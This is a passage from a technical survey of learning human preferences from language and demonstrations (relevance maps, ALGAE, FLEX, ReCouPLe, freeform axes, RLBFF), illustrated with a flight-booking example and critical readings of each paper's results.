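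The improvement over corrections alone was 21% in the study, compared with an average of 54% in simulation over the same three scenarios, so testing with tidy simulated remarks seems to overstate the benefit considerably. Everyone in the study also taught the same behaviour, which they had just watched. This is probably easier than explaining a preference of their own.

In an earlier pilot with 12 expert users and a robot arm, however, the language-only method and QuickLAP had similar errors, possibly because experts phrase their remarks in terms of the features they know the robot has. Users of a booking app will probably talk more like the 15 drivers.

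### Guessing the preference behind a change in behaviour

Both of these systems start from something the person said about their preference, whereas *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* deals with preferences that people leave out of their instructions. In its main example, someone shows a robot how to throw away a can, walking straight across a shirt on the floor but taking a detour around a drill. The instruction is "Throw away the can" both times.

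The method has four steps:

1. The program looks for pairs of demonstrations in which the paths differ by more than a set distance, although the instruction leads to the same relevance map for both. Such a pair suggests that something unstated affected the person's behaviour.
2. GPT-4 receives a list of what the two scenes have in common and what is present in only one. It proposes preferences that could explain the change, each with a score, and the scores have to add up to 1.
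3. If the scores clearly favour one preference, the program accepts it. Otherwise it asks the person to state their preference in their own words.
4. The accepted preference, such as "avoid electronics", goes into the prompt that produces the map.

The program measures GPT-4's uncertainty by the entropy of the scores, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. The entropy is zero when one preference has all the probability, and it grows as the scores become more even. The program outputs a question when the entropy reaches 1.0.

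The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, which affects when the program asks a question. If GPT-4 scores two explanations at 0.5 each, the entropy is exactly 1.0 with base 2, so the program asks. With natural logarithms it is 0.69, and the program picks one of the explanations without asking.

Entropy over explanations can also trigger unnecessary questions. "Avoid electronics" and "avoid expensive things" are different preferences, but both make the robot avoid a laptop. Measuring how much GPT-4's candidates disagree about the feature map would make more sense, since only that disagreement changes what the robot learns.

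The researchers found that entropy was higher for personal preferences, such as a favourite food, than for preferences that most people share, such as keeping away from a hot stove (p = 0.005). They chose the threshold of 1.0 from these results. Nobody has shown that this threshold works on other tasks or with other language models, whose scores may be more or less spread out.

Simulation experiments covered nine common preferences that the instructions left out. Robots tended to succeed more often with the inferred preference than with a map based on the instruction alone or with no map, but the improvement was significant for only four of the nine. Each test used five scenes, so the results were noisy.

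Twelve people then took part in a study of personal preferences. In one condition they described their preference in a sentence, and in the other they corrected GPT-4's list of relevant features by hand. Describing the preference took significantly less effort and was less frustrating, with no significant difference in how well people thought they had done. Robots trained on the described preferences succeeded more often than robots that relied on GPT-4's best guess. The researchers judged success by the lists that the same people had made by hand, so the result suggests that GPT-4 could recover much of a person's list from one sentence. The study shows that the answers are useful, but because everyone stated a preference for every scenario, it doesn't show whether the entropy test asks at the right moments.

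The method also worked on a real four-legged robot, which walked around a laptop and over a pair of trousers after demonstrations with a drill and a shirt. A clear weakness is that GPT-4's prompt includes only the fact that the behaviour changed, not how it changed. A person who takes a wide detour around a drill and one who walks over to pick it up would produce the same prompt. Masked IRL and QuickLAP avoid this problem because their prompts include the paths or the changes in the features.

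A flight-booking program could use the same kind of contrast. Suppose a traveller who asks for "something cheap" takes the cheapest flight on Monday but pays $60 more than the lowest fare on Friday. The program can list how Friday's flights differed from Monday's. If the cheapest flight on Friday had a six-hour stop, the length of the longest stop is a good candidate for the feature missing from the map.

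### Choosing what to ask

A system that can ask only a limited number of questions should choose the most informative ones. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) applies this to a robot that must fetch one of several similar objects. A model that can process images lists properties of each object, such as colour and shape, and the program asks about the property that would most reduce its uncertainty. The program also takes into account how easily a person can answer, because a hard question may get a wrong or hesitant reply and lead to more questions.

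Suppose a parser building a relevance map assigns a probability of 0.5 that price matters and 0.95 that Delta matters. A reliable answer about price removes one bit of uncertainty, and one about Delta removes 0.29 bits. The choice of question should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Under swap augmentation, wrongly marking a feature 0 does more lasting damage than wrongly marking it 1, so a program could mark Delta 1 without asking and save its questions for features it would otherwise mark 0.

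In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues describe a robot that works out what to ask without any remark from the person. Their program measures how much each feature varies across someone's demonstrations and compares this with the variation in simulated paths that do or do not take the feature into account. High variation could mean that the person doesn't care about the feature or that they weren't paying attention to it, so the robot names the feature and asks for new demonstrations that consider it. The question follows a template, as in "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop."

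Twelve people taught a real robot arm in this way. On average, new demonstrations improved the learned reward only when the robot had named the feature. The reward got slightly worse when the robot just asked for more demonstrations or first showed what it had learned so far. The robot always named the right feature, so the study doesn't show what would happen if it asked about the wrong one. The participants also knew all four goals of the task in advance, so a reminder was enough. A traveller may have to work out for the first time whether they care about a feature.

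In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues replace the new demonstrations with comparisons, which take less effort. The program sorts features into three groups and gives the weights in each group a different starting distribution. It keeps the learned distribution for features that the person taught well, starts again from an uninformative one for neglected features, and starts close to zero for features that a language model classifies as irrelevant. A relevance map has no equivalent of the neglected group, because the parser must assign 0 or 1 to a feature such as price even when its relevance is uncertain.

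The program then picks pairs of paths that differ in the neglected features and prompts the person to concentrate on those features. In simulation, the new starting distribution beat standard comparison learning by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. In a user study, the distribution and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together.

The explanation also changes how the program interprets the answer. The program assumes that the person judged only by the named features, so it leaves the others out of the formula for the choice. If a traveller is told to think about price but picks a flight because it is on Delta, the program will draw the wrong conclusion about price. Using pairs that differ only in the named features would reduce this risk.

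Language models can't be counted on to ask for clarification on their own. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models placed pieces by following instructions that were sometimes ambiguous. When given images, GPT-5 asked for clarification in 16.7% of turns, GPT-5.5 in 6.2% and GPT-4.1 in 3.5%. The models asked more often when their estimates were more spread out, but the link was weak, so high uncertainty didn't reliably lead to a question. An explicit rule, such as asking when entropy exceeds a threshold, at least lets the developer control how often people get questions.

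### Whether stated confidence can be trusted

QuickLAP's update and the entropy test both depend on a language model's estimates of its own uncertainty. These estimates are calibrated if they match how often the model is right. For example, about 80% of the answers with a stated confidence of 0.8 should be correct.

QuickLAP has a stricter requirement, because it uses the confidence m to set a variance. Under its formula, a confidence of 0.9 implies that the proposed shift is typically within about 0.13 of the true change in weight, and a confidence of 0.5 implies within about 1.2. The prompt doesn't explain this scale to GPT-4o, which picks shifts between 0 and 6 while the true weight on cones is 20 or 40. Unless the car already starts near the right weight, errors far above 0.13 must be common. The system can still do well in the tests because the error measure ignores the overall size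 of the weights.

Abi Nader and colleagues acknowledge that they assume calibration. They didn't test it directly, but they consider their results a sign that the assumption is reasonable in practice. They suggest deliberately changing the confidence values to see how the learned weights respond, and the formula implies that the response could be large. When r is 1, raising m from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the shift's share of the update from 41% to 79%. Even moderate overconfidence would therefore make the model's guess outweigh what the driver did.

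Research on other tasks gives reason to doubt that a model's stated confidence measures its certainty. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that the confidences models state for programming answers cluster on the same few values whether the answers are right or wrong, even after training aimed at calibration. If GPT-4o gives 0.8 to most shifts, good and bad, then m works more like a constant than a measure of certainty.

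Part of the problem may come from how developers train models to reason. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that rewarding a model only for correct answers makes its calibration worse, since a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. The remedy is to subtract a Brier score from this reward. The Brier score is the squared difference between the model's stated confidence p and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The resulting reward is 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) uses the same formula.

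The reward makes honesty the best policy. If the model's answer is right with probability q, its expected reward is:

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p²

This is highest when p equals q. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, the model was mostly confident when it was wrong before training, but gave most of its wrong answers with low confidence afterward. That is more encouraging than the clustering in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, but both results concern questions with a known right answer, and a remark about a preference often has no agreed answer to train on.

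A developer could still check a parser's calibration on the flight data. The parser would give a probability for each of the eight entries, and the developer would compare those probabilities with careful readers' maps instead of the true weights, so that what users left unsaid doesn't count against the parser. Even 100 descriptions would give 800 entries, enough to tell whether entries marked 0 with 90% confidence are wrong a tenth or a third of the time.

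## When the feature list lacks what the person values

Even an accurate parser with well-calibrated confidence can mark only the features on its list. The flight list, for example, has no entry for legroom, departure time or the risk of a delay. Most methods take the list as given. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, for instance, Merker and colleagues assume that the robot already has a set of candidate features. Some preferences also don't fit any list of separate features.

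### Preferences that the flight list can't express

Suppose a traveller writes "plenty of legroom, please" and cares about nothing else. If legroom is not among the eight listed features, the correct map is eight 0s. Suppose JetBlue has more legroom than the other airlines, and the traveller picks a JetBlue flight over any other 73% of the time. A learner that uses only ordinary comparisons then gives JetBlue a weight 1.0 above the other airlines. This weight stands in for legroom and predicts the traveller's choices well until an airline changes its seats. Swap augmentation with the correct map would remove the weight and leave a reward that gives every flight the same score. The most useful map would mark an airline that the traveller never mentioned, so correct parsing can do harm when the list is incomplete. Drivers in QuickLAP's user study often gave instructions that matched none of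 its features, which suggests that such gaps are common.

A different problem arises when a person values an object as a whole, as in Peng and colleagues' example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball. A learner that knows only each ball's bounciness, colour and size has to explain the choice by one of these, and may conclude that the person dislikes orange. Adding an entry for the whole object, with a 1 for a football and a 0 for anything else, fixes this. The flight list already has four such entries for airlines, so the learner can represent a traveller's preference for Delta separately from any preference about seats or punctuality. But a weight on Delta gives no information about how much the traveller would like an airline that isn't on the list. Peng and colleagues leave a full analysis of such preferences to later work.

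The preference "i prefer delta if affordable" depends on a combination of two features. A developer can make the reward linear again by adding their product as a new feature, which is 1 only for an affordable Delta flight. The eight flight features form 28 pairs, but six of these combine two airlines, so their products are always zero. Adding the other 22 products would lengthen the list from 8 features to 30.

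*Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) avoids the longer list by passing each feature through a learned function that also receives the rest of the situation and returns a reshaped value between 0 and 1. For Delta, the function could return 1 when the fare is low and 0 when it is high. The weight on Delta still sets how strong the preference is, while the function determines when it applies. The relevance map would need a 1 for price as well as for Delta, because swapping the flights' prices can change which one the traveller picks.

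Written text is hard to work with because a program can't swap the toxicity of two answers without rewriting them. A politer version may also be longer or vaguer, so the person's original choice between the two answers may no longer hold.

### Proposing a missing feature

A missing feature often leaves a trace in behaviour, because the person keeps choosing options that the learned reward ranks lower. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, use this trace to extend the list. Their method, ALGAE, learns from demonstrations and repeats four steps:

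1. The program fits a linear reward to the demonstrations with the current features and finds the path that this reward ranks highest.
2. GPT-4o receives that path, the person's demonstration, a description of the scene and the current list. It names one new feature that explains what the demonstration does better.
3. GPT-4o writes code that calculates the feature from the recorded data, and the program adds it to the list.
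4. The program fits the weights again and compares the new best path with the demonstration. If they still differ too much, it goes back to step 2.

The researchers tested ALGAE on a simulated robot arm that carries a coffee cup. They left one relevant feature off the list, then moved the goal to see whether the learned reward still worked. The best possible path scores 1, the worst scores 0, and a random path scores between 0.36 and 0.39. Two of the comparison methods have the language model propose everything at the start, without seeing a demonstration next to a worse path.

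| Missing feature | ALGAE | Model proposes all features | Model proposes features and weights | No features, raw measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Height above the table | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Angle of the cup | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Distance from the person | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.39 |

The reward learned from raw measurements did no better than chance, which shows how much a good feature list helps when there are few demonstrations. Language models that had to guess all the features in advance proposed many irrelevant ones. ALGAE did best on three of the four features. On the fourth, distance from the person, it tied with the method that also proposes weights, although the paper says ALGAE did best on all four. In simpler grid worlds, ALGAE scored at least 0.99, and the two prompting methods scored between 0.72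 and 0.90.

When two features were missing, ALGAE found them one after the other. It also worked on a real four-legged robot with three demonstrations per task. One task was to carry a wet rag without dripping on a textbook. The method that proposed features and weights did worse on the robot than in simulation because it included the robot's position relative to every object in a cluttered room.

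These tests don't address how to tell when the list is complete, which is a difficult part of the problem. In step 4, the program used the true features to measure the difference between the paths, but a real system wouldn't have those features. The researchers suggest that a person could judge the robot's behaviour instead. For flights, the language model could check the list by comparing the traveller's next booking with the flight that the learned reward ranked first.

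ALGAE is also limited to features that code can calculate from the recorded data. If the airline's data don't include legroom, the model may correctly infer that legroom matters to the person, but ALGAE can't measure it. Because GPT-4o picks the most likely explanation, the researchers expect ALGAE to work only when the person's preference agrees with the model's common sense.

### Adding, widening and removing features

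ALGAE never removes anything, so its list can fill up with features that have stopped being useful. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents a successor called FLEX, which edits the list when a person corrects the robot in words. Suppose a kitchen robot's list contains its distances from the goal and from the fridge, and someone says "Don't burn yourself on the stove." GPT-4o then makes three kinds of edit:

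- **Add:** It checks whether the current features cover the correction. They don't, so it proposes the distance from the stove and writes the code.
- **Generalise:** It states the intent behind the correction and widens the features to match. The distance from the stove becomes the distance from heat sources, which include the kettle.
- **Mask:** It decides for each feature whether the robot needs it, and the program drops the fridge.

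The first two edits change the feature list, and the last edit is a relevance map over the changed list. Asking about each feature separately gave more consistent masks than asking for the whole mask at once, which is some direct evidence for using separate questions in a parser.

The researchers tested each edit separately 105 times and compared the output with the edit they expected. Adding was wrong 8.6% of the time, generalising 5.7% and masking 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would contain at least one error.

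The complete system did better than that might suggest. The table gives its average score in grid worlds on the same scale from 0 to 1. In "Long list and mask", the language model lists every feature it can think of and then masks the irrelevant ones. This tests whether a relevance map would be enough if the feature list were much longer.

| Method | Needs a new feature | Needs a wider feature | Needs a feature removed | Needs all three |
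|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Long list and mask | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| One prompt for the whole new list | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

A longer list helps with a missing feature but not with one at the wrong level of generality, such as "stove" when the person means anything hot. The long list scored only 0.43 in another scenario, which needed one feature added and one removed. This is odd because an exhaustive list should have contained the stove. The comparison also favours FLEX because the researchers built the scenarios around its three edits.

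Widening a feature is the riskiest edit for personal preferences. In one of the test scenes, the laptop is labelled "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic", and the phone is labelled "metal" and "electronic". Somebody had to write this fixed list of labels. Even with it, "Don't go near the laptop" could mean electronics or metal objects, and only common sense suggests electronics. *GIFT* (2026) has the same problem when it infers the intent behind demonstrations in order to apply a learned reward to new objects. It beat methods that compare objects by appearance or description on more than 50 unseen objects, but the language model varied unpredictably in how broadly it stated the intent.

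Twelve people corrected a simulated robot arm with FLEX, ALGAE and the long-list method. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both for understanding what they wanted (p = 0.006 against ALGAE and p = 0.031 against the long list), but not for ease of use. The researchers had assigned everyone a sensible preference, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and they expect FLEX to fail on personal or counterintuitive preferences, which are the ones a list is most likely to lack. FLEX uses words only to choose features, so it can't learn how strong a preference is from "stay even further away from the laptop".

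### Turning a reason into a direction

ReCouPLe, the method from Hwang and colleagues that separates the part of a reward explained by a stated reason from the remainder, works with three vectors of the same length instead of a feature list. A frozen language model turns the task description into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ, and a trainable network turns each robot path into a vector φ. The reward of a path is the dot product φ·θ, and its two parts are:

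reason part = (φ·ψ)(θ·ψ) / |ψ|²

remainder = φ·θ − reason part

The reason part is the reward that remains after projecting the path's vector onto the direction of the reason. In an invented example with two dimensions, the first stands for size and the second for colour. The person prefers path A "because the cube is larger", so ψ = (1, 0). Let θ = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose the untrained network gives path A the vector (2, 1) and path B the vector (1, 2).

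| Path | Reason part | Remainder | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

The total reward is higher for B because of colour. The strict version of ReCouPLe trains the reason part alone to predict the choice, with a Bradley-Terry loss of −log σ(1.2 − 0.6) = 0.44, and penalises the squared difference between the remainders, (0.8 − 1.6)² = 0.64. As the remainders converge, A's advantage in size gives it the higher total. The looser version trains the difference in the reason part to exceed the difference in the remainder, and adds the ordinary loss on the total reward. In both versions, a further penalty stops the reason part from accounting for the whole reward.

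A traveller could therefore give legroom as a reason even if no list contains it, but the network still has to detect legroom in the data about each flight. The vectors θ and ψ also never change during training, so if the language model gives a reason and a task perpendicular vectors, θ·ψ stays zero and the reason can't affect the reward.

Most of the method's benefit comes from the penalty on the remainder. Without it, average accuracy in the cube tests with reversed colours fell from 87% to 73%. The exact wording of the reason mattered little. When the researchers replaced the single reason with 16 paraphrases, such as "smaller cube is not picked", the strict version's accuracy at picking up the larger cube rose from 82.0% to 86.7%.

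Reasons also helped on a new task for which the model had seen no comparisons. After training on three tasks of pushing or placing a puck, two of which had a wall in the way, the strict version ordered 66.3% of pairs correctly on a new task without a wall. The same model without reasons ordered 54.7% correctly, barely above chance. But when the model learned four cube tasks together, the strict version did worse on one of them than a model without reasons, at 86.0% against 90.7%.

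All of these reasons came from a program that knew the true reward, so none was vague, mistaken or made up after the fact. The method also needs far more data than a short feature list does. In the test of picking up the larger cube, the strict version reached 73.3% with 200 comparisons per task and 91.3% with 2,000. With the same increase in data, the model without reasons rose only from 57.3% to 69.3%, because the extra comparisons mostly repeated the misleading link between colour and size.

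### Letting people name the axes

Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, ask people for the features directly. Someone watches two recordings of a robot, types in the qualities worth comparing, such as "speed" or "hygiene", and says which recording is better on each. One reward model learns all of these axes. It takes the axis as text, so it can in principle treat "fast" and "speed" alike, and its loss is the Bradley-Terry loss summed over the axes that the person named:

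loss = −Σₖ log σ(r(better on axis k | axis k) − r(worse on axis k | axis k))

An axis that nobody mentions adds nothing to the loss, so the omission has no effect on the reward. In swap augmentation, by contrast, the omission counts as evidence that the axis is irrelevant.

The reward model is a version of Qwen that can process images and has about four billion parameters. The robot's control program then trains on recordings labelled with their scores on every axis, and the user asks for high scores to get good behaviour. Each result in the table comes from 20 attempts. The overall-preference method learned from roughly as many judgements, except for the shorts, where collecting that many would have cost too much.

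| Task | Named axes | One overall preference | Imitation of demonstrations and successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Put toast on a plate | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Fold shorts | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

The bowl task exaggerates the advantage of named axes, because the other two methods cannot take a request for a particular bowl. Without that task, named axes average 0.73 and imitation 0.40, which is still a large gap. Torne and colleagues use the toast example to explain why overall preferences gave weak results. One robot may use the spatula properly but drop the toast, while another delivers it with its bare gripper, and people struggle to say which is better overall.

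The toast task is also the clearest test of open-ended axes, which people name themselves. The researchers chose the axes in advance for table setting and the bowls, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether they did so for the shorts. People compared 295 pairs of toast recordings and used 41 labels, which the researchers grouped into six topics. Each judgement took a little over half as long as a single overall preference, because people made several judgements from one viewing. But they made about five per pair, so each pair took roughly 2.7 times as long as it would have with a single overall preference.

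A robot trained with separate axes can combine behaviors in ways that nobody demonstrated. In one simulation, the recordings showed a robot placing a nut on the left peg quickly or slowly, but on the right peg only slowly. A robot trained with separate axes for speed and peg placed the nut on the right peg every time, and took 27% less time than a robot that imitated the recordings. The simulations used a fixed output for each axis instead of text, so they support using separate axes but did not test open-ended language.

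The process still ends with a fixed list, because the control program for the toast uses five axes (speed, smoothness, damage to the toast, hygiene and quality of plating) in place of the 41 labels. Torne and colleagues call this a limitation, but it could be an advantage for a flight system. Each axis score is a number that describes an option, so it can serve as a feature in a linear reward, and a parser can mark that feature 1 or 0 for the next traveller. Freeform preferences would then supply the list of features, and each traveller's comparisons would supply the weights, which the robot method leaves for the user to set.

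### Attributes of written answers

For text, *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) avoids swapping by judging one answer at a time. The researchers started with 40,821 prompts, each with two chatbot answers and written feedback on each answer from up to three people. The language model DeepSeek-V3 turned the feedback into attributes, each with a verdict. For example, a reviewer's comment that some code needed comments on a certain line became "includes inline comments: no". The model had to quote the words that supported each verdict, because it tended to invent attributes otherwise.

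The reward model, based on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, receives a prompt, an answer and an attribute, and predicts yes or no:

r(answer | attribute) = log P(yes) − log P(no)

A program can therefore score an answer for toxicity without producing a less toxic copy. As with freeform preferences, an attribute the reviewer doesn't mention creates no training example, so it isn't wrongly labeled 0.

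Three volunteers checked 126 of the extracted attributes, and a majority agreed with the extraction in 88.9% of cases. This is a rare measurement of how accurately a model parses people's own statements without a fixed list of features. The volunteers could catch wrong attributes and wrong verdicts but not omissions, because they saw only what the model had extracted.

Wang and colleagues compared the result with a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and answers. The third row shows the new model's results when it must use "accuracy of information" for every question instead of an attribute suited to the question's category.

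| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Named attributes, suited to the category | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| Named attributes, always accuracy | 81.9 | 70.9 |

On JudgeBench, most of the improvement comes from choosing a suitable attribute at test time, and the Bradley-Terry model is never given that information. The two benchmarks also mainly measure correctness. On a third benchmark, which the researchers made from people's judgements of qualities such as clarity and repetition, named attributes scored 91.6 and Bradley-Terry 89.5, a difference of about ten answers out of 487.

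The training data fit shared standards better than personal taste. Wang and colleagues kept an attribute only if every other reviewer of the same answer had raised something similar, which reduced 1.2 million attributes to about 100,000. A looser filter lowered the benchmark scores, so the agreement requirement makes sense for a general chatbot. But it removes any quality that only one of the three reviewers cared about. The remaining 1,414 distinct attributes are a useful list, and users can type in others, but the model doesn't work out which of them matter to a given person.

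### What a person can still check

If the feature list is short, an app can show the traveller the whole map. A traveller who sees "price: doesn't matter" can correct it without knowing how the reward model works. The open-ended methods differ in how well they preserve this ability to check and correct the map.

| Method | Training data | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance map, mushroom study | Up to 60 comparisons per reward | Every entry |
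| ALGAE, real robot | 3 demonstrations per task | Feature names, weights and code |
| ReCouPLe, main cube tests | 1,000 comparisons per task | Scores of whole paths |
| Freeform Preference Learning, real robot | 239 to 325 pairs per task, with several judgements each | Score on each named axis |
| RLBFF | About 33,000 judged answers | Verdict on each attribute |

The tasks differ too much to rank the methods from the table, and learning from camera images takes a lot of data with or without language. But the ALGAE row shows that going beyond a fixed list doesn't always require a large dataset. In ALGAE, the code connects the name of a feature to the options, so the learner only has to find one more weight. ReCouPLe and Freeform Preference Learning must learn that connection from people's judgements. Hwang and colleagues attribute the weaker results of Masked IRL's language-only baseline to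 accidental patterns in the demonstrations, which a model that has only the text easily picks up.

Errors are harder to count without a fixed list of features. A researcher can compare eight entries with an oracle map, but there is no single correct choice of which features to list. FLEX had to specify the expected edits before it could measure any error rates. For a method like ReCouPLe, the practical test is to change one property of an option and check whether the score changes. Reversing the cubes' colours was one such test, but developers can only test the properties they think of.

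A flight system could keep its eight features and still detect when they aren't enough. The earlier example prompt has the parser quote the words behind each entry, so a program could collect the words that no entry quotes. If "plenty of legroom" is among them, the program should skip the swaps for that comparison, since the traveller may have chosen JetBlue for its legroom. If the same phrase goes unquoted for many travellers, the developer knows which data to add. Nobody has tested this method, and it can't detect values that travellers never mention.
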